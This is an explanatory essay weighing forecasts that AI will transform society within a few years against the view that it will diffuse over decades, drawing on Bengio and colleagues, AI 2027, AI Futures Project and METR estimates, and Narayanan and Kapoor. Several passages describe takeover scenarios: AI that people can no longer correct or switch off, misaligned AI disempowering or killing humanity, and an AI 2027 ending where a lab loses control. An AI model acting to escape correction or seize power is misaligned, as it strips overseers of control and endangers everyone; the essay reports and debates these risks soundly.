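# Could fast gains in AI capability greatly enlarge AI's effect on society within a few years?

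## The claim and the steps it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people ordinarily need intelligence to do, such as writing, programming, planning or proving theorems. Companies build the leading systems by training large neural networks, which are programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers agree that these systems have improved quickly for more than a decade, but disagree about the consequences. Some expect further gains to remake science, work and politics within a few years. Others expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adjust.

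In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors wrote that increases in AI's capabilities and autonomy "may soon massively amplify AI's impact". They posted a preprint in October 2023, and the journal *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's systems. Their co-authors include other well-known computer scientists, such as Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and specialists in law and public policy from Canada and China. A few have ties to companies that build AI. The group calls it a consensus paper, but the consensus is among its 25 members. AI researchers as a whole held a much wider range of views, and still do.

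*Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Autonomy* is how long and how widely a system can act towards a goal without human direction. A model that answers a hard chemistry question and then does nothing until it gets another has a lot of capability but almost no autonomy. Bengio and colleagues thought the AI of their day had limited autonomy, but they pointed to work that was changing this. Developers had quickly adapted OpenAI's GPT-4 to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and operate other software. A model set up to take many steps towards a goal using tools is now called an *AI agent*.

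### The argument for rapid progress

The argument starts with spending on training. Bengio and colleagues wrote that this spending was tripling each year for leading models, and that technology companies had the cash to pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones. In a note, they based this range on the $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities that Alphabet, Google's parent, held at the end of 2022. By comparison, one estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the whole process at more than $100 million.

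Each dollar was also buying more. AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective a year, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient, so the same result took less computation. Bengio and colleagues do not combine the three rates, but they can be multiplied. Three times the spending, on chips 1.4 times as cost-effective, buys 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times as much computation. If algorithms are also 2.5 times as efficient, the effective input to training grows by a factor of 4.2 × 2.5 = 10.5 in a year.

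These numbers are estimates from 2023 and 2024, and some are better supported than others. The 2.5 comes from research on computer vision, not on the language models that now dominate the field. The 4.2 has better support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, puts the growth of training compute (the computation used to train a model for release) at roughly four to six times a year since 2010. Performance has tended to follow a power law, in which every doubling of the input brings the same fractional improvement. Ten times the input therefore does not mean ten times the ability, and inputs have to keep multiplying to keep progress steady.

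Bengio and colleagues count AI itself among the drivers of AI progress, alongside money, chips and algorithms. Engineers were already using it to automate programming, produce training data and help design chips. Their examples, such as a code-completion tool at Google, are modest by present standards, but they indicate a loop in which better AI helps to make better AI.

They also see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. AI had already passed people in narrow fields, such as strategy games and predicting how proteins fold. Software runs faster than human workers, takes in more knowledge, and exchanges information at higher bandwidth, and its owners can make millions of copies of it. These points don't establish how long it would take AI to pass human level more generally, or whether present methods can get it there.

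The paper predicts that once AI matches or beats human workers on both capability and cost, its use will increase massively, along with the opportunities and risks that go with it. It argues that competition could push companies, governments and armies to hand over more decisions to AI, because one that keeps paying people to check those decisions may lose to a rival that has stopped. This is plausible, but it is the least supported part of the case, since the paper cites measured rates for the growth of inputs but only an expectation for the speed of adoption.

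Bengio and colleagues also write that they do not know how long the missing capabilities will take to develop. They ask readers to take seriously the possibility that highly powerful generalist systems, able to outperform people across many critical domains, will arrive "within the current decade or the next", and they use that possibility to argue for early preparation. Taken literally, that range runs to the end of 2039, so interpreting their "soon" as two or three years goes beyond what they claim.

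### Four steps

The claim, in the strong form that people now debate, comes apart into four steps:

1. AI capability keeps growing fast.
2. AI speeds up its own development.
3. The speed-up continues until AI systems surpass human experts.
4. Capable systems change society quickly.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. Capability growth could falter because of a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. Sarma and colleagues list each of these as a plausible cause of a new "AI winter". Current methods might also have a limit. Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, argues that models trained to predict text cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan.

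AI could also write nearly all of a laboratory's code without much changing the pace of research. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, speeding up progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are four different things. He cites the example of software engineering. AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, but he reports that they ship products moderately faster and still need engineers.

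The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a milestone for this step in its forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) exists, roughly, when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. An AI that makes researchers several times more productive does not qualify if the company still could not do its research without them.

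Suppose a SAR exists and improves AI software. The improved AI then makes the next round of improvements faster, and the cycle repeats. This is a *software feedback loop*, which many writers call recursive self-improvement. It might lead to the second milestone Lifland and colleagues use, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They expect such a system to be able to automate all white-collar work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that many forecasters treat getting from SAR to TED-AI as one more step in AI research, when it may depend on things outside the lab, such as data from other fields. An AI that excels at improving training code still needs some source from which to learn litigation or management. Evidence that AI research is speeding up doesn't show whether that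 obstacle exists.

Even a TED-AI would face practical obstacles to changing society. It takes time to build factories, persuade regulators and reorganise firms, and workers may resist. How much these obstacles would slow a technology that can itself do expert work is a separate dispute, mostly among economists.

Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about 41%. But very large effects don't require all four steps. Steady growth in capability and quick adoption could transform an economy even if AI never sped up its own development, though that feedback loop would bring the change sooner and probably make it bigger. Some harms require hardly any adoption. A few people can do damage with a system that is very good at breaking into computers.

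Most of the disagreement is about speed, as the philosopher Dan Williams argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). Williams is sceptical that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is imminent, but he thinks enthusiasts are broadly right about where AI is heading. In his view, the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, the resulting systems less powerful and more uneven, and the effects more gradual than enthusiasts expect.

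### What a date refers to

In this debate, a *timeline* is a forecast of when a named level of AI will arrive. People often quote the date without naming the level, which makes them appear to disagree more than they do. Sarma and colleagues separate three events. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people build it into widely used products and ways of working. Finally, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs, security or international politics. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

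*Transformative AI* comes at the end of that sequence. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. By that definition, AI is not transformative until it has changed society. A SAR, by contrast, could run for months in one company's data centres before outsiders knew of it.

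The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap partly to the wording of the questions and partly to the difference in milestones, since they take full automation to require economic deployment as well as capability. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is even less clearly defined. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. By that definition, he judges a model released in November 2026 to be "almost" there. He also notes that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

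*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events that people mean by "timelines". One is a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. This point could pass while daily life looked ordinary, if companies and governments had come to depend on systems that they could neither correct nor switch off. Bengio and colleagues warned of the same danger, an irreversible loss of human control. For someone worried about it, the year in which the economy visibly changes is the wrong one to watch, because by then it may be too late to act.

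Clearer definitions would not end the argument, however. Sarma and colleagues find that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### AI in December 2026, and three positions

AI is now far more capable than when the *Science* paper appeared. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures each system's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. Williams reports that on certain software tasks this horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI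 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. AI's abilities are still uneven, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

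The AI Futures Project expects AI to have very large effects soon. Its forecast depends on the automation of AI research. It thinks a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would build better AI faster than people can, and that systems that surpass experts in every field would quickly follow. Lifland and colleagues now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect society to absorb AI over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they group AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in their sense. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) stands by this framework but now says it holds unless and until some discontinuity occurs, for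 instance through recursive self-improvement. Even so, he denies that any milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Other researchers, such as Ege Erdil, who models the economics of automation, expect a historic economic transformation, but later than the AI Futures Project does. They doubt that automated AI research would be enough to cause it. They think AI would also need experience of many kinds of work outside the laboratory, and a transformed economy would need chips, power stations and machines in quantities that take years to build.

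## The case for very large effects within about two years

The argument for very large effects by about the end of 2028 is that AI will soon do long stretches of expert work unaided, and that AI companies will use it first on their own research. That research would then produce systems so capable that slow institutions would no longer limit how quickly AI affects society. Someone can accept this argument without believing that firms and governments have become quick to change.

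### What an hour of attention buys

Gains in AI capability and autonomy multiply each other's effects. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, argues that once people automate a task, computers do it far faster and on a far greater scale than people did. But someone still has to tell the system what to do and check its work. As long as that is true, running extra copies of an AI adds very little, because the person supervising them has limited time.

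To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a person needs 15 minutes to specify a task and check the result, whatever the task. That person can hand over four tasks an hour. If each would take a human expert one hour, an hour of the person's attention produces 4 hours of expert work. If the AI can manage 16-hour tasks, the same hour of attention produces 64 hours of work, or 32 if the AI succeeds only half the time. At 64, a person who did this for a full eight-hour day would direct as much work as 64 experts do in that day. The gain comes from giving the AI longer tasks to do on its own. An AI that did the one-hour tasks faster would not help, because the person could still hand over only four an hour.

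The return is much smaller if checking time grows with the task. Suppose specification still takes 15 minutes, but checking takes a tenth of the time an expert would need to do the work. A 16-hour task then uses 15 + 96 = 111 minutes of attention, and the return falls from 64 to about 8.6, or 4.3 at a 50% success rate. The return can never exceed 10, however long the tasks become. Failures that are hard to spot reduce it further, because someone has to find out which half of the work to throw away. The return is therefore highest where a computer can do the checking, as it can with a formal proof or the running time of a program.

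METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This result compares the two models with each other, not with working without AI, and it comes from a single task with an easily measured score, which favours AI. Still, it is direct evidence that a newer model can help people get much more done with each hour of their attention.

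### The scenario *AI 2027*

An AI company can put such systems to work on its own research before anyone else has them. It has the computers and the staff who know the models best, and it doesn't need to persuade customers or regulators first. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how this might happen. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that takes over its programming and then its research, and by the end of 2027 it has superintelligence. A Chinese competitor is close behind. In one of two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and loses control of its AI, which eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and keeps control, and a small group of technology executives and government officials ends up with most of the power.

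The year in the title is earlier than the team's middle estimate. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI improving AI) had slipped from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. He kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning events had about a one in five chance of moving at least that fast.

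The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group's own estimate of *uplift*, how many times more a worker gets done with AI than without it, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue at the leading AI companies was 80% of the predicted level, and one of the scenario's authors replied that it had since passed that level.

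By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by as much as it does five months later in the scenario. In the spring, events had lagged furthest behind the scenario on a similar measure. This is only one measure, though, and other parts of the scenario have not come true. In the scenario, China's government pulls the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but there was no sign of this by the summer.

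### The forecast of November 10, 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates had been moving earlier for most of the year. In the spring, the group was forecasting when AI would reach *Automated Coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

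The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the doubling in the company's pace. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. Under their own model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which more productive employees do not by themselves provide.

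They then estimated when a SAR would arrive in six ways.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR | Includes further speed-up from automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 | No |
| Self-reported uplift | Uplift, as workers report it, keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | No |
| Share of research tasks automated | Work at Anthropic keeps shifting to AI as it has recently | Late 2027 | No |
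| Uplift per index point | Each point of capability multiplies uplift by more than the last did, and this factor keeps rising steadily | July or December 2027 | No |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | The software feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating | Some time in 2027 | Yes |
| Full model, filtered | Only simulated futures that match the 1.7-times speed-up count | February 2027, or later with a second filter | Yes |

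Lifland and colleagues say that the first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation. The extrapolation based on index points seems to leave it out too, since they describe modelling the speed-up as something the full model adds to their simple extrapolations. If AI continues to accelerate research, this omission would make all four dates too late, but each method also has weaknesses that could make its date too early.

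*Research taste* is skill at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. It matters because computing power is scarce, and a researcher with good taste wastes less of it. The method extends recent progress in a straight line to estimate when AI's taste would be good enough for a SAR. The two dates differ only in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs. A straight line is a modest assumption for this debate, but it starts from a few months of unusually fast progress, and that pace may not last.

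The uplift method depends on people's estimates of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too high. It is also very sensitive to the growth rate. Suppose researchers now get twice as much done with AI as without it, an uplift of 2, and that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. Uplift then rises from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and, after 20 months, 17. If the gain doubles every eight months instead, reaching 17 takes 32 months. Lifland and colleagues also think a plain exponential may underestimate growth, so the method's forecasts could be too early or too late.

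The third method extends the trends in a graph Anthropic has published, which shows how much of its research work AI does at different levels of independence. The trends are steep, with Claude leading less than 1% of the company's research and development work in February and more than 26% in August. But a share can rise quickly and then stall, because AI usually takes over the easiest tasks first. A company still needs its researchers if the last 5% of the work delays everything else, and by definition a SAR has to do that 5% too.

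The fourth method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each additional point has recently multiplied uplift by a larger factor than before, and the method extends that trend in a straight line. It gives December 2027 if workers report their uplift accurately, and July 2027 if AI was automating nothing important a year ago, because the whole rise must then have happened within twelve months.

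Davidson, who studies AI-driven growth at the research group Forethought, built the toy model in the fifth row. It puts superintelligence about a year away if better software alone can keep progress accelerating, without more computing power. Whether software can do this is one of the main questions in dispute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which he calls "far from inevitable". He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

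The full model simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about factors such as the value of research taste. For the filtered forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the typical future they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September, which is partly why the forecast date is so early. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most futures that passed the first filter.

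This last result deserves some caution. Keeping only a small and unusual fraction of a model's runs gives sensible dates if the model was right and the world turned out to be one of its fast cases, but poor dates if the model was wrong in some way nobody has identified. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model went wrong but could not reach firm conclusions about why. They also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

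The agreement among the six methods also provides only limited reassurance, because most of them rely on less than a year of information that Anthropic either reported about itself or let METR see. An error in that information would shift several dates at once. The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but he is now less comfortable with them and thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution is less than a factor of 1.7, and the filter selects the wrong futures.

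A cruder calculation gives an even earlier date. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

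Others find the new forecasts reasonable but a little overconfident. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that people have started to expect superintelligence in that year by default, when it is only a real possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if developers did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of the change in opinion in November was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their pace of work for months.

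### What changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had been among the more cautious commentators. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automating AI research would produce a great deal of progress in a single year, leading to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

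Some of the evidence for fast gains comes from inside the AI companies, but progress in mathematics is also an important part of it. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024, they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar award.

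The philosopher Toby Ord points out that this progress is uneven. AI is beginning to automate proof, he writes, but there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel grants that AI is much better at well-defined problems, but he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about a conjecture largely for the understanding that comes from settling it. An AI company wants to know which changes make training cheaper or a model smarter, and it can use the answer without a theory of why it works. Answering thousands of small, clear questions would therefore be far more useful to the company than to the mathematicians.

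Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Others already knew that *attention*, a technique that lets a network relate distant parts of a text to each other, made training easier to run in parallel and carried information across longer passages. Drawing on conversations with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, Patel suggests that somebody could have combined these ideas two years earlier. A system that could draw on all the literature and work without rest might have done so.

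The analogy is weakest on checking, where the attention example was also weak. A computer can verify a formal proof without an experiment, but a new training method needs a trial run, which takes time and expensive chips. Davidson also raises the possibility that many useful algorithms emerge only at large scale, in which case small trials would miss them. A shortage of computing power could then delay testing even if AI produced plenty of good ideas.

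Patel's new view is about what AI research will produce and does not depend on present models being good employees. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that they lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. A disappointing experience with AI in an office is therefore weaker evidence against his view than one might expect.

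### Paul Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano expects events to move at least as fast, and he has spent more time on how they would affect society. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He previously led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) and headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a chance of maybe one in three that superintelligence exists within a year if developers do not slow down. He means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

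On this view, most of the usual obstacles to adoption would not prevent enormous effects. A system capable of overthrowing a government could do so without firms reorganising around it or anyone buying it. Christiano also argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people with little chance against it. This is his reply to those who think AI needs long experience of the outside world before it can surpass experts in other fields. No one has yet built the kind of system he describes, so his prediction is harder to test than a claim about how fast research is going.

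Christiano said the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within the next 6 to 12 months looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying in a public lecture the same month that there was "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally. The larger figure covers collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so it does not directly conflict with the first. He offers both as rough judgements, and neither comes from a model.

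He is especially worried about theft. He thinks the leading companies cannot protect their systems well enough, so a company that built something dangerous and held it back might still have it, or the methods for making it, stolen. The company would then find it very hard to slow down just when it most needed to. He wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms now, until they can keep their models and research secrets safe. Lifland and colleagues share the concern, and think China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR built in the near future, and perhaps the finished model.

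## The case that society will absorb AI over decades

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's economic and social effects will take decades, even if AI becomes far more advanced than it is today. They argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that many steps separate a better model from widespread use. The slowest steps depend on things outside the model, such as clinical trials, professional rules, the habits of staff and the way firms organise work. A company cannot get past these by improving its software, even if the software is improving itself.

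On this view, news about AI capability should hardly affect anyone's estimate of how quickly society will absorb AI. A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology told readers who had accepted the view after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. A breakthrough should not count against the view either, so AI's successes in mathematics, which did a lot to change Patel's mind, barely weaken it. This also makes the view hard to test, because it fits both fast and slow progress in the laboratory.

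### Four stages, each with its own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt their framework from research on how innovations spread. They separate four stages that people often treat as one when they talk about "AI progress".

| Stage | What happens | Example from software | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and more capable models | Language models | Computing power, cost, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
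| Product development (their "innovation") | Companies turn a capability into something people can use | Coding agents | Reliability, and learning from failures in real use |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use the product | Programmers try out agents, then work out sounder methods | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, customs and laws change to suit it | Perhaps software made for each team instead of for millions of users | Reorganisation, regulation, and getting many parties to move together |

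In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan called the last stage "adaptation". He thinks it takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early. The later stages also affect the earlier ones, since developers learn what a product lacks by watching people use it. But many people won't use it until it improves.

Anyone with a phone or a web browser can use a new model on the day a company releases it, whereas electricity needed cables and motors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this instant access has probably made AI's diffusion slightly faster. But their AI as Normal Technology distinguishes deployment, which gives people access, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the system, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering,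 fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also withdraw their earlier explanation that AI adoption feels unusually fast only because of a cognitive bias. People now have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it, when in the past high prices and slow roll-outs gave them years to get used to the idea.

The distinction is sound, but their example also shows how quickly an obstacle can disappear. They report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, so a single product change removed a barrier that millions of people had not overcome on their own. Barriers inside a hospital or a ministry are probably tougher, and the argument that society will take decades to absorb AI depends on them.

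### Limits outside the laboratory

One limit is the need to test AI in the real world when mistakes could have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving, which produced better data for improving the technology. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand driving in each round.

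Tests done before a tool is put to use can miss serious faults. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict the condition early.

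Even accurate agents can be too erratic to trust. If an agent gets 70% of its test tasks right and always succeeds on the same ones, a firm can hand over those tasks and keep the rest, but if it fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between these two cases. The team therefore measured reliability itself, for models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

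Another limit is tacit knowledge, the things an organisation's staff know but have never written down. AI can't learn these from text, so it has to learn on the job. For complex work, it may have to learn separately in each organisation, since firms often refuse to share sensitive data and privacy law may forbid it. Many firms could then be teaching their own systems much the same lessons, without benefiting from each other's progress.

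Regulation and liability slow the use of AI by design. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They give safety as a major reason. Doctors who let AI make bad decisions risk malpractice suits, and regulators restrict which medical devices doctors may use. A new treatment often needs trials on thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, however quickly AI identifies it.

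Some of these limits are choices. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let experiments on people and organisations scale up rapidly for the sake of AI development, so their forecast is partly a recommendation. A government that feared losing to a rival could loosen many rules within months, and Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push in that direction. Loosening rules can't shorten a five-year observation of patients, so the medical example is stronger than most of the others.

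### How factories took up electricity

The main historical example is the electrification of factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor take from the economic historian Paul A. David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterwards.

Narayanan compares the idea that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for human workers with factory owners' first attempts to use electricity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with gears and belts carrying its power through the building. Owners at first replaced only the engine, and they gained little because the old layout made no use of electricity's ability to deliver power wherever it was needed. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line. Through trial and error across many industries,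 they also had to find new ways to supervise, hire and train workers, who now had more autonomy.

The electrification of factories shows convincingly that organisations can take decades to make good use of a new technology. It is weaker evidence about how long they will take with AI. A factory is expensive to rebuild, but an insurer or a law firm can change how it handles paperwork without rebuilding its offices. AI can also help plan the changes, which an electric motor could not do.

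### Can AI help with its own adoption?

The forecast in AI as Normal Technology relies on organisational bottlenecks, and a reader asked the authors what happens if AI reduces them. Their general answer is that better capabilities won't remove these bottlenecks, because many of them are problems of coordination. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm done by the delay in upgrading it. Earlier technology has also sped up much of the work that is easy to speed up, so AI often improves a part of the process that wasn't a bottleneck.

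In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply this to software engineering, where coding agents have spread fastest. They describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". An engineer decides what to build, writes the code, and then delivers it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. AI shortens the middle stage, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. If AI made coding ten times faster and the other two-thirds took as long as before, the overall speed-up would be 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/30), or about 1.4 times. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.5 times.

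This ceiling holds only while people do the other two-thirds. Narayanan and Kapoor think greater capability alone won't automate the outer layers. That is believable for accountability, since customers and courts want a person or a firm to blame. It is harder to believe for testing and maintenance, which better agents could plausibly take over, or for much of the work of adopting AI within a firm, such as connecting old databases or writing down procedures. OpenAI sends engineers to customers to do some of this work, which looks no harder to automate than other engineering. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from those that are slow to change. So Narayanan and Kapoor have answered the objection where a delay comes from regulators or from many parties who must agree, but much less fully where a single firm could act alone.

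### Does the outside world set a speed limit?

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan discussed this theory in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Narayanan argued that AI has to learn to handle unusual cases inside organisations doing real work. Developers must wait for that experience to build up, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

Cotra's main objection was that skills might carry over from areas where AI can practice easily. After ten million attempts at video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. These numbers are illustrative, but Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how much skills would carry over. Cotra also doubted that reliability would need years of slow improvement. If AI became as good as people at noticing its own errors and learning from a few examples, much of its unreliability might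 disappear at once. Narayanan conceded that closing the gap between capability and reliability does not logically have to take long, though he thinks it will.

Cotra's other worry was that AI companies would use AI almost entirely for their own research, where few of the usual limits apply. They would sell just enough to keep investors interested, and leave products such as a good personal assistant until more capable AI made them easy to build. The rest of the world would see little change for a few years and then a great deal. Narayanan replied that much of the necessary learning has to come from deployment, and that effects on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

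They were also asking different questions, as Cotra pointed out, so both could be right. Narayanan was thinking about how long AI will take to reach every job, which depends on the most cautious adopters. Cotra was asking where explosive consequences might first appear, especially from illegitimate uses that no regulator or cautious manager holds back.

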